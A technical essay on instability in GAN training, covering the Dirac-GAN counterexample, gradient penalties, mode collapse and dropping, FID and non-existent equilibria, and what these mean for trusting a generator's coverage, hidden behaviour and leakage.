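# Instability in adversarially trained generators and what it means for trusting them

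## How a generator and a discriminator are trained together

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together so that one learns to produce synthetic data, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and within a few years it was among the leading ways to generate realistic images. The strongest systems now use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, as Lu (2026) notes in a textbook on generative models. Developers still use adversarial training in speech synthesis, image upscaling and fast image generators that imitate a slower diffusion model.

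MNIST, one of the datasets in the 2014 experiments, is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. To produce images like these, the generator, G, takes in a latent vector z (a list of, say, 64 random numbers) and computes an image from it. One latent vector might give a 7 and another a 3. The discriminator, D, which some papers call a critic, takes in an image and returns a single number, its score. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights so that its scores separate real digits from generated ones.

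Training changes the generator's weights less directly. Because the discriminator is differentiable, the training software can compute how each pixel of a generated 7 would have to change to move its score towards the scores of real digits, and can then use that result to adjust the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real digit. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017) stress in *Generative Adversarial Networks* that it learns about the data only through the discriminator. When training ends, the developer usually discards the discriminator and keeps the generator, so any fault that the discriminator did not penalise stays in the finished model.

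### The objective

A single formula serves both networks. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write it as

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))], where f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)).

θ stands for the generator's weights and ψ for the discriminator's. The first average is over random latent vectors z, and the second is over real samples x. Training changes θ to make L smaller and ψ to make L larger.

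The function f increases with t, from large negative values towards zero, so L is large when D is high on generated images and low on real ones. The discriminator maximises L, so a high score in this notation means "generated". Many papers use the opposite convention.

The 2014 paper has the same objective in other clothes. Its discriminator returns a probability that an image is real. Call that probability P(x) and set P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(D(x))). L then becomes

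E[log P(x)] + E[log(1 − P(G(z)))],

which is the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that they use the letter D for what is P here. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. A score of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% that the image is real.

Suppose the generator is fixed, and at any given image let a be the probability density of the real data and b that of the generator's output. The best possible discriminator gives the image the probability y of being real that maximises a·log y + b·log(1 − y), which is y = a/(a + b). As a score, this is D = log(b/a). For example, suppose sevens make up 10% of the real digits but only 5% of the generated ones, and real and generated sevens otherwise look alike. The best discriminator then gives each 7 a two-thirds probability of being real, or a score of about −0.69. The generator can lower L by producing more sevens,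 which is the right correction.

### What the ideal result covers

With the best discriminator substituted into the objective, L equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the data and the generator's output. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. The lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, and it reaches that value only when its output distribution matches the data distribution exactly.

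A Nash equilibrium is a pair of settings, one for each network, at which no change to one network alone improves that network's objective. If the networks are powerful enough to represent any function, this game has only one equilibrium: the generator's output has the same distribution as the data, and the discriminator's score is 0 everywhere on that distribution. In practice, training can at best search for a local equilibrium, where no *small* change to one network alone helps. Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019), in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the ideal one.

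Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the ideal equilibrium if the discriminator attains its optimum before every change to the generator and each change acts directly on the generator's probability distribution. Under those conditions, the objective is a convex function of the distribution with a single lowest point, so small enough downhill steps must reach it.

Neither assumption describes what a developer does. A developer changes the generator's weights, and changing one weight alters thousands of possible images at once, sevens and threes together. Changing the distribution directly would mean, for instance, making one particular 7 slightly more probable and adjusting the rest only enough to keep the total at one. The objective is not a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the weights, so the proof does not apply. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded this, but defended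 using neural networks because they perform well in practice despite the lack of guarantees.

The ideal result thus describes where the game's solution lies, but leaves open whether gradient steps on the weights will ever reach it. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, judged that there was no theoretical argument that training deep networks this way should converge, or that it should not. Mescheder and colleagues supplied a counterexample to convergence in 2018.

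### Simultaneous and alternating updates

In joint training both networks start from random weights and change together. At each step the software draws a small batch of real digits and a small batch of latent vectors, computes the gradients of L, and moves the weights by a small amount h, the learning rate. With simultaneous updates, both moves start from the same state:

θ becomes θ − h·(gradient of L in θ), and ψ becomes ψ + h·(gradient of L in ψ).

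With alternating updates, one network is updated first, and the other then computes its gradient against the updated network. The 2014 procedure alternates, with k discriminator steps for every generator step. A large k would keep the discriminator near its optimum, as the proof requires. But Goodfellow and colleagues considered that full optimisation required too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would also make the discriminator overfit. They used k = 1. Two years later, in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow preferred simultaneous updates with one step for each network, based on practical experience, but noted that many other researchers disagreed.

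Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, kept one training step for each network but gave the two networks separate learning rates. They argued that the discriminator can stay close to its best response without extra steps if the generator changes slowly enough. None of these choices has become a settled remedy, and Yazdani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Depth*, still describe both simultaneous and alternating descent as prone to instability.

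GAN training is difficult because it has two objectives. An ordinary classifier has one loss, and a sufficiently small step down its full gradient reduces that loss. In a GAN, a step that improves the discriminator can undo the generator's previous gain, and vice versa, so each step can improve the network being updated while the pair makes no overall progress.

The order in which the two networks are optimised also matters. The ideal result concerns a generator that minimises L against the *best* discriminator. If the discriminator is instead fixed at some moment in training, the generator's best response is to return the one image with the lowest score for every latent vector, rather than a variety of digits. Gradient training does not clearly favour the first problem over the second, and Goodfellow's tutorial gives this as a possible reason why generators so often lose variety.

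Most developers also modify the generator's half of the objective. Early in training the generated digits are smudges, the discriminator gives them high scores, and the curve f is almost flat there. At a score of 5 its slope is about 0.007, so the generator receives almost no correction when its output is worst. The 2014 paper therefore proposed the non-saturating loss, in which the generator maximises log P(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − P(G(z))). In the score notation, it minimises log(1 + exp(D(G(z)))), whose slope at a score of 5 is about 0.993, roughly 150 times as steep. Both versions push the score down and have the same fixed point. With the non-saturating loss, however, the two networks no longer optimise a single quantity in opposite directions, so the minimax analysis does not describe the game developers actually run. Wiatrak and colleagues judge that the change eases the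 vanishing gradients but contributes to oscillation.

### Non-convergence, mode collapse and mode dropping

Non-convergence means that training circles or diverges instead of approaching an equilibrium. If training on the digits circles, the generator might draw mostly ones after 10,000 steps. The discriminator then learns to score ones as generated, and after 12,000 steps the generator draws mostly sevens. Once the discriminator scores sevens as generated too, the generator returns to ones. Goodfellow's tutorial reproduces a similar toy experiment with clusters of points in a plane instead of digits, in which the generator covers one cluster at a time and keeps moving to another. Divergence is easier to notice because gradients explode and the digits turn into noise.

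A mode is a distinct kind of sample in the data, such as one digit. Mode collapse, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario", means that many different latent vectors give nearly the same output. For example, a hundred latent vectors might all produce the same slanted 1. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, in which many images share a colour scheme or show one dog from several angles, is common. With digits, partial collapse could produce many sevens that all have the same crossbar.

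Mode dropping means that the generator never produces some whole kind of data. The hundred images might show the other nine digits in varied handwriting but no 4s. This fault is harder to see because each image is good and the sheet as a whole looks varied, so someone has to know that 4s should be there and look for them.

Mode dropping and mode collapse can occur separately. A generator that never draws a four but varies the other digits has dropped a mode without collapsing. One that draws all ten digits, each in only one handwriting style, has collapsed without dropping a digit. But if each handwriting style counts as a separate mode, the second generator has dropped nearly all of them.

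Many papers use the terms interchangeably, which causes confusion. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain the difference in a footnote and then treat the terms as synonyms for any generator whose output does not cover the data. Heusel and colleagues write "mode collapsing" for output that falls on a few modes, which mixes the two ideas. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which applies Huang's method to embryo images, credits the design in a single sentence with both preventing mode collapse and encouraging the generator to learn several modes. A developer who reports "no mode collapse" may have checked only that the samples differ from one another, and a generator that never draws a 4 would pass that check.

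### Fréchet Inception Distance

When a generator produces images of digits, researchers can find which digits are missing by labeling each image with a classifier and counting the labels. Photographs of faces or streets don't fall into a short list of categories, so researchers instead compare overall statistics of the generated and real images, usually with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced.

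The calculation starts from Inception-v3, an image classifier whose training used the ImageNet photographs. Each real training image passes through this network, and its last pooling layer turns the image into a list of 2,048 numbers, the features. From these lists one computes the mean m′ and the covariance matrix C′, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The same steps on 50,000 generated images give a mean m and a covariance C. Then

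FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the means and covariances agree. If there were only one feature, the formula would reduce to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², with s and s′ for the standard deviations: the squared gap in the average plus the squared gap in the spread.

Heusel and colleagues tested the FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and foreign images, and it rose with the amount of damage every time. Lee and Kim (2026) report in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that the FID remains the de facto standard for images, but they also show cases where individual images improve while the FID gets worse. Dropping a mode normally raises the FID by shifting the mean or the spread of some features, but blur raises it too, so a reader cannot tell from the FID alone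 which of them happened.

### Three questions about trust

Trust in a generator is too vague to test until we specify what would count against it. We can check whether the generator covers the data it is said to cover, whether it does anything its owner does not know about, and whether it leaks training data or invents content.

Instability affects coverage most directly, because mode dropping is by definition a failure of coverage. Coverage can be tested by drawing samples and counting how many fall in each category. If 4s make up a tenth of the data, a faithful generator would produce 100 images without a 4 only about once in 38,000 tries, so a single batch of 100 with no 4s is already strong evidence of mode dropping. The test weakens quickly for rarer categories. If something occurs once in 10,000 images, a faithful generator would still miss it in 37% of batches of 10,000. Counting also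 can't reveal gaps in categories that nobody has listed.

A generator may also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret input. For example, a digit generator could draw ordinary digits for ordinary latent vectors but a particular face for one secret vector. Random sampling would almost certainly never find that vector, so neither the count of digits nor the FID would reveal the backdoor. Nothing in the definitions above connects backdoors with instability, and either a stable or an oscillating training run could produce a generator with or without one. Only experiments can show whether unstable training makes hidden behaviour more likely or harder to notice.

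A generator leaks when it reproduces a training example or reveals that some example was in the training set. In the first GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues printed generated digits beside the most similar training image to show that the model had not memorised the set. In his tutorial, Goodfellow argued that generators resist overfitting because they have no opportunity in practice to copy examples they never receive. This inference looks weak because the generator receives gradients from a discriminator that has processed every training example, which could let it copy them indirectly. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the discriminator memorised real samples.

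A generator that starts from a random latent vector is supposed to make up a digit. But a generator can also take an image as its input, such as a blurred digit to sharpen. Its output should then show the same digit, so inventing content is a fault. If the blurred digit was a 3 and the generator returns a crisp 8, it has invented content. The discriminator may well not penalize this, because in the basic objective it scores only whether an image resembles real digits, and a crisp 8 does. To find the error, someone has to compare the output with the original digit.

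## Proofs that training can circle instead of settling

Mescheder and colleagues' counterexample is a GAN with only two weights. They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator always returns its only weight, θ, whatever its latent vector. The discriminator gives a number x the score D(x) = ψx, so its only weight, ψ, is the slope of a line through zero. Successful training would bring both weights to 0, the only equilibrium, where generated samples equal the real ones and every number has the same score.

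Restricting the discriminator to a straight line loses nothing in this example, because optimising over ψ gives the same Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants, as optimising over all possible functions. The ideal result therefore still holds, and any failure must come from how the weights change.

### Two weights on a circle

The score of a real sample is always 0, so the objective is L = f(ψθ) + f(0). Its slope in θ is f′(ψθ)·ψ, and its slope in ψ is f′(ψθ)·θ. With simultaneous updates and a learning rate h,

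θ becomes θ − h·f′(ψθ)·ψ, and ψ becomes ψ + h·f′(ψθ)·θ.

For the standard f, f′(t) = 1/(1 + exp(t)), which is 1/2 at t = 0. Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1. The first step leaves θ unchanged, because a flat discriminator gives the generator no gradient, and raises ψ to 0.05. The second step lowers θ to about 0.998 and raises ψ to about 0.099. θ is now moving towards its correct value of 0, but ψ, the discriminator's slope, keeps growing as long as θ is above 0. The slope is therefore steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. Once θ is below 0, ψ falls and eventually turns negative. θ then rises back to 0 and overshoots again.

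With extremely small steps we can treat this as continuous motion. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is then

2θ·(−f′(ψθ)·ψ) + 2ψ·(f′(ψθ)·θ) = 0,

so the distance from the equilibrium never changes. From θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the weights travel round a circle of radius 1 forever.

Most of the literature studies such motion through eigenvalues. Near the equilibrium, θ changes at the rate −f′(0)·ψ and ψ at the rate f′(0)·θ. The matrix of these coefficients, the Jacobian, has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0), and its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which a small displacement grows or, if negative, shrinks. The imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero and the weights rotate at half a radian per unit of time, so a full turn takes about 126 steps of size 0.1. The weights cannot converge to the equilibrium, even very slowly, because θ²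 + ψ² is conserved. The zero real part alone would not prove this, because the matrix leaves out the higher-order terms.

Steps of finite size make things worse. Each simultaneous step moves the weights along a tangent to the circle, so they land outside it. Working out the squares gives

new (θ² + ψ²) = (1 + h²·f′(ψθ)²)·(old θ² + ψ²).

With a learning rate of h = 0.1, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by √1.0025, or by about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps lowers the total factor to about 1.9, but no positive learning rate makes the distance shrink.

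With alternating updates, the outward drift disappears. For one step each, the eigenvalues of a full round of updates are

1 − α²/2 ± √((1 − α²/2)² − 1), with α = h·f′(0).

At h = 0.1 both eigenvalues have an absolute value of exactly 1, so to a first approximation the distance from the equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks. The linearised updates keep θ² + ψ² − αθψ constant, so the parameters stay on an ellipse that is almost a circle. This is not a proof for the full nonlinear updates, but Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles and no sign of convergence in simulation. Taking n discriminator steps per generator step doesn't help, because it multiplies α by √n and the eigenvalues keep an absolute value of 1 until α exceeds 2, when the equilibrium becomes unstable.

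Separate learning rates of the kind Heusel and colleagues proposed do not help either. Their argument relies on the discriminator staying near its best response, but for any θ other than 0 the Dirac-GAN has no best response, because a steeper slope always raises L. The non-saturating loss helps only slightly. In continuous time, the distance from equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/√t, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as long as the training so far. Training with simultaneous steps of any fixed size remains unstable.

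### Where damping comes from

The Dirac-GAN lacks damping, meaning that nothing returns ψ to 0 once the generator is right. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) that a GAN has damping under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns simultaneous training near an equilibrium where the generator matches the data and the discriminator's score is 0 on all of the data. If the steps are small enough, weights that start close enough to the equilibrium approach it exponentially fast.

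This is a surprising result, because the objective does not have the bowl shape that ordinary convergence proofs require. Even with a linear generator and a linear discriminator, it can be dome-shaped in the generator's weights. But when the discriminator gives everything a score of 0, every generator achieves the same value of L, so at the equilibrium itself the generator's side is flat. The Jacobian there has the form

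J = [ −Q, P ; −Pᵀ, 0 ],

with the discriminator's weights first. P describes how each network's weights affect the other's gradient, which produces the rotation. Q describes how strongly the objective pulls the discriminator's own weights back, which produces the damping. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that all eigenvalues have negative real parts if Q is positive definite (it pulls back in every direction) and P has full column rank (the discriminator's gradient responds to every change in the generator's weights). They also handle the common case in which several settings of the weights are equally good.

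With the linear discriminator D(x) = ψx, Q is a single number, half the average of x² over the real data. In the Dirac-GAN all the data sit at 0, so Q is 0 and only rotation remains. If the real data instead follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation σ, and the generator produces the same curve shifted by θ, then Q = σ²/2. A sloped discriminator gives real samples on one side scores that are too high, which lowers the objective it is maximising. So ψ returns to 0 once the generator matches the real data.

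The damping can still be too weak to be useful. For small σ in this example, simultaneous training converges only if the learning rate is below 2σ², which is 0.02 for σ = 0.1 and 0.0002 for σ = 0.01.

The two results are consistent because Nagarajan and Kolter assume that every generator close to the equilibrium can produce exactly the same set of samples as the data. This assumption can hold for a bell curve, which still covers the whole line when shifted sideways, but not for a single point, which becomes a different point. They also give a weaker version, which requires the discriminator to be smooth in a particular way around the data. Mescheder and colleagues judge that condition hard to meet in practice without knowing in advance where the data lie.

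### Why the example matters for images

Images resemble the single point more than the bell curve. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but a generator with 64 latent numbers can vary its output in at most 64 independent ways at once. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that the outputs of such a network lie on surfaces that take up no volume in the surrounding space. They cite strong evidence that real images also concentrate near a low-dimensional surface.

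Two neighbouring pixels in the corner of a digit image are both black in every real image, so the difference between them is always 0. A discriminator can therefore give this difference any weight without changing the score of any real digit. If θ is the difference in the generated images and ψ is the discriminator's weight on it, we have the Dirac-GAN again. If the generator makes one corner pixel slightly too bright, ψ grows, and it is still large when the generator has corrected the error.

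In general, the objective depends on the discriminator's scores at the samples, but not on how the score changes as an image moves off the surface of real images. Even if the generator matched the data perfectly, the score could still slope in a direction leading off that surface. Nothing in the basic objective would remove this slope, and it would push the generator away from the data again.

### Gradient penalties and noise

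R1 and R2 are gradient penalties that supply the missing damping. Mescheder and colleagues simplified an earlier penalty into

R1 = (γ/2)·E[‖∇D(x)‖²], averaged over real samples, and R2 = the same expression averaged over generated samples.

∇D is the discriminator's slope with respect to the pixels in every direction, including across the surface, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty enters only the discriminator's update. At the ideal equilibrium the slope is 0, so the penalty is also 0 and that equilibrium remains a solution.

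For the Dirac-GAN both penalties equal γψ²/2, and the discriminator's update gains the term −hγψ. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

With γ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i. At a step size of h = 0.1, each simultaneous step then multiplies the size of a small disturbance by √0.9525, or about 0.976, compared with √1.0025 when γ = 0. The weights still rotate, but after 100 steps the disturbance has shrunk to about 9% of its original size.

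Too heavy a penalty slows convergence. At γ = 1, the rotation near the equilibrium vanishes and the convergence factor is 0.95 per step. At γ = 5, the discriminator's slope stays so close to 0 that the generator receives little correction, and the slower of the two eigenvalues gives a factor of about 0.995.

Instance noise has the same effect. It adds random noise to both real and generated samples, which turns each point into a bell curve. In the Dirac-GAN, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives exactly the same eigenvalues as a penalty of weight 0.5. This agreement is expected, since the earlier penalty that R1 simplifies began as an approximation to instance noise.

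For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with R1 or R2 regularization converges at a geometric rate when it starts close enough to the equilibrium, even if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The proof covers simultaneous and alternating updates with small enough learning rates, provided that the generator can match the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any mismatch.

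### Which methods converge locally

Mescheder and colleagues compared whether nine training methods converge when started near the equilibrium. They distinguished data that have a density over the whole space from the general case, which includes data on thin surfaces.

| Method | Data with a density | General case |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | No | No |
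| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-centred penalty with extra weighting | Yes | Yes |
| R1 | Yes | Yes |
| R2 | Yes | Yes |

The Wasserstein GAN sets f(t) = t and limits the steepness of the discriminator. With the best discriminator, its objective measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and this distance changes smoothly as the generator improves. But the curvature of f, which multiplies Q, is 0, which removes the damping. Nagarajan and Kolter found that such a GAN can orbit its equilibrium even when the data are spread out. In the Dirac-GAN, the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, and a fixed number of gradient steps cannot follow that jump.

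WGAN-GP replaces the hard limit with a penalty on slopes that differ from a positive target. The slope must be 0 at equilibrium, so the penalty pushes the discriminator away from equilibrium, and ψ keeps jumping by an amount that does not shrink. DRAGAN's penalty is also not centred on zero. Consensus optimisation penalises the size of both networks' gradients, which adds damping but can also create new resting points that are not solutions.

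A "no" in the table means that the method fails to converge in at least one known case, not that it usually fails. For the two Wasserstein methods, the "no" also assumes a fixed, finite number of discriminator steps per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues thought that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal might restore convergence. They acknowledged that developers had used WGAN-GP successfully and left the explanation to later research. A "yes" means only that the method converges when training starts near an equilibrium, and training with R1 alone has still diverged in experiments.

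### When the discriminator is too good

Arjovsky and Bottou showed why training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step fails with the original loss, even though it would match the ideal proof more closely. Two curves drawn at random on a sheet of paper may cross at isolated points but almost never run along each other. The same is true of thin surfaces in the space of images. If real and generated images lie on two such surfaces, some discriminator can separate them perfectly, apart from a negligible overlap, and be constant on each. Its slope is then 0 almost everywhere on both, so the generator learns nothing from it.

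The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is then at its maximum, log 2, however close together the surfaces are. Against the best discriminator, L = −log 4 + 2·log 2 = 0 whether the generator produces blurred smudges or nearly perfect digits. The objective is still lowest at an exact match, but it doesn't show how to change the generator to get there.

A nearly perfect discriminator gives the generator a small gradient rather than none. Let ε bound the discriminator's error in both its output (a probability) and its slope, and let M bound the average sensitivity of the generated images to the generator's weights. The size of the generator's gradient is then less than M·ε/(1 − ε). This bound is about 0.0101·M when ε is 0.01, and about a tenth of that when ε is 0.001.

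Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked good. In the best case, the generator's gradient under the original loss fell by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps.

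The non-saturating loss avoids the vanishing gradient, but it divides the generator's gradient by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the sample is real, which is almost 0 when the discriminator is almost perfect. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the errors in the discriminator's output and slope are independent random noise, the resulting updates have infinite variance. They admitted that independence is too strong an assumption. But in their experiment, the gradients did grow quickly and become noisier as the discriminator improved, and following them made the images noticeably worse.

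A developer using these losses therefore has to choose how much to train the discriminator, because too little training makes its corrections inaccurate and too much makes them vanish or become erratic. Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding noise to the samples, which thickens the two surfaces until they overlap. The same instance noise damps the rotation in the Dirac-GAN, but they proposed it to make the objective informative.

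### Games without an equilibrium

*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018), an Oxford dissertation, treats vanishing gradients as a special case of a wider failure, in which a solution may exist but gradient steps do not reach it. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that some GANs have no pair of settings at which neither network can improve by changing alone. In their theorem, the real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1, but the generator's output cannot have a standard deviation above 1. Suppose the data are one-dimensional, with a standard deviation of 2. The closest the generator can come is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0. The best discriminator against it gives the score log 2 − 3x²/8, which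 is highest in the middle, where generated samples are too common, and falls towards the edges. If this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower L by shifting all its output to one side. The best discriminator then changes too, and gives high scores on the side the generator has moved to. The proof covers the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator, and two kinds of Wasserstein GAN under further conditions.

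The ideal result guarantees an equilibrium only for a generator that can match the data exactly, but an equilibrium can sometimes exist without an exact match. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that the Wasserstein versions of the game have an equilibrium when the data are narrower than the generator's narrowest output.

The guaranteed equilibrium has a drawback. The developer has only a finite set of training images, so a generator that matched their distribution exactly would produce only those images. Farnia and Ozdaglar call this overfitting, and it would undermine trust because the generator would leak its entire training set. They note that leading designs restrict the generator in ways that prevent an exact match, which also removes the guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

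They then tested whether GANs that appear to train well end at an equilibrium. They trained three standard designs on MNIST and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. In each of the six runs, they then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a local equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have improved, but in every run it improved rapidly while the images deteriorated. The images had been good only because the discriminator kept changing along with the generator.

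This experiment shows that the finished networks were not at a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show why. They would fail the same test whether training circled an existing equilibrium or there was no equilibrium at all.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium. It lets the discriminator respond to a change in the generator before one judges whether the generator has improved, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance the discriminator moves. They proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN meets this standard. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium when the penalty is large enough to prevent the discriminator from moving, and to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the generator commits first and the discriminator then gives its best response,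 when there is no penalty. "Converged" can therefore describe several end states, and a developer who reports convergence should specify which one.

### Newer theory

More recent proofs extend this to somewhat richer models. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single real point with many well-separated ones and lets the generator move a set of points directly. The discriminator is a kernel method, which is mathematically close to a very wide neural network. It builds a smooth function from bumps around the samples, and a term with weight λ keeps this function small.

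When one generated point lies near one real point and has the same probability, the rates at which a disturbance dies away include λ/2 ± √(λ²/4 − c). Apart from the sign convention, this is the R1 formula with λ in place of γ and a constant c in place of f′(0)². Damping and rotation therefore oppose each other in the same way even with a far more flexible discriminator.

Their analysis also gives usable limits on the learning rates. If the generated points near a real point carry less probability than the real point, training is stable when the discriminator's learning rate is below 2/λ and the generator's is below λσ², where σ is now the width of the bumps. Wider bumps make the discriminator smoother, so the generator can use a higher learning rate.

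The result changes when too many generated points crowd onto one real point. Suppose the real point carries 10% of the probability and each generated point carries 4%. Two generated points carry 8% and can rest stably on the real one. Three carry 12%, and any small displacement then grows, whatever the learning rate. This instability is useful because it breaks up the oversupply. However, the undersupply with two points is stable, so local stability does not guarantee coverage, and training can still reach a bad local minimum.

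In 2025, Huang and colleagues extended the analysis to a relativistic loss, which scores a generated sample against a real one instead of scoring each alone. They found that training with this loss can also fail to converge without a penalty, and that adding R1 or R2 makes it converge locally under assumptions similar to those of the 2018 analysis.

### What local proofs on small models leave open

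The convergence theorems apply only near an equilibrium, but a developer starts training from random weights. The theorems do not specify how near a real network must be, so nobody can check whether a particular run ever gets close enough. Nagarajan and Kolter stressed that their analysis is local and does not establish that suitable equilibria exist. The R1 theorem assumes that the generator can match the data, and Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that practical designs violate this assumption. Mescheder and colleagues left the case where the generator cannot match the data, and the effect of finite samples, to future work.

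The negative results apply only partly to large networks. The Dirac-GAN disproves any claim that unregularised GAN training always converges, but it has only two weights, so it does not show how often networks with millions of weights circle, or how wide the circles are. Mescheder and colleagues also described kinds of stable equilibrium that unregularised training may have, but did not know when these exist for high-dimensional data. Circling is also hard to observe in practice. They knew of no measure that reliably detects non-convergence on images, so they made their detailed comparison on two-dimensional data, where R1 and R2 did only slightly better than training without a penalty.

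Even a proof that training converges would not rule out hidden behaviour. These theorems are about how the distribution of generated samples compares with that of the data, and a backdoor tied to one secret latent vector would leave the generated distribution practically unchanged.

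## Proofs that a generator can omit part of the data

A generator can omit part of the real data even when its training converges. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) proved in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that the original objective has many local minima where this happens. At such a minimum, every small change to the generated samples makes the objective worse, even though a larger change would improve it.

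### Two real points and two generated samples

The simplest example has only two real samples, the numbers x1 and x2, which are equally common. The generator has two latent vectors and returns y1 for one and y2 for the other. The discriminator can be any continuous function and always reaches its optimum before the generator moves, so the objective L depends only on y1 and y2.

Suppose both generated samples are at x1. The real data have probability 1/2 there and the generator's output has probability 1, so the best discriminator gives x1 a probability of 1/3 of being real. This contributes

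½·log(1/3) + 1·log(2/3) ≈ −0.95.

Only real samples occur at x2, so the discriminator's probability there approaches 1 and the contribution approaches 0. In total, L is about −0.95.

Now let y2 leave x1 for a place where there are no real samples. The discriminator can recognise y2 as generated with near certainty, so y2 contributes nothing. At x1 the real and generated probabilities are now equal, which makes L about −0.69. The generator minimises L, so its position has become worse. If y2 goes on to reach x2, L falls to −1.39, the lowest possible value. (Sun and colleagues' own figures are half as large, because they divide by the number of real and generated samples together.)

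Every route from x1 to x2 therefore starts by increasing the generator's loss. The generator's gradient depends only on how the discriminator's score changes around the generator's own samples, which are at x1, so the excellent score that the best discriminator gives x2 doesn't help the generator get there.

This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the objective is convex, because their proof concerns changes made directly to the generator's probabilities. If a tenth of the probability were removed from x1 and added at x2, L would fall from −0.95 to −1.18, and moving a quarter would lower it to −1.32. There is no barrier, because no probability passes through the empty space between x1 and x2. But when a neural generator's weights change gradually, its output for a given latent vector also changes gradually, so the sample has to cross that space. Sun and colleagues expect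 this difference to matter more for high-resolution images and small datasets, where samples lie far apart.

### Exponentially many bad minima

The general theorem concerns n distinct real samples and n generated ones. If every generated sample is on a real one but at least two share the same spot, the arrangement is a strict local minimum with a worse value than full coverage.

The reason is that each additional generated sample to land on the same real sample lowers the objective by less. The first lowers n·L by 1.39, the second by 0.52, and the third by 0.34. Moving a generated sample off a real one that it shares with others therefore always raises the objective, even though it would lower the objective more if it reached a real sample that has none.

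There are nⁿ − n! of these bad minima. For three samples, that is 21 of the 27 possible arrangements, and for ten samples, it is all but 3.6 million of 10 billion. The generated samples are numbered in this count, so many of the minima omit the same real data. The theorem also covers the hinge and least-squares losses, two common alternatives that, like the original loss, score real and generated samples separately.

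Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to the single decision boundary in such losses. Suppose both generated samples start far from the data, on the side nearer to x1. The discriminator places a boundary between them and the real samples. The generator moves both just across it, the discriminator shifts the boundary to separate them from the real samples again, and after several rounds both are close to x1. The loss rewards the samples only for crossing the boundary and doesn't require them to cross at different places.

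The result carries over from the positions of samples to the weights of a generator only under extra assumptions. The generator and discriminator must both be expressive enough, and continuous changes to the generator's weights must be able to produce any continuous movement of its samples.

### Whether training gets stuck there

A bad minimum in this analysis is extremely narrow. L jumps as soon as a generated sample moves off x1, because the discriminator can be any continuous function and so can separate the two points however close they are. A real discriminator is smoother, which can reverse the result. In the kernel model of Becker and colleagues, the two generated samples on x1 would drift apart because together they have twice the probability of x1.

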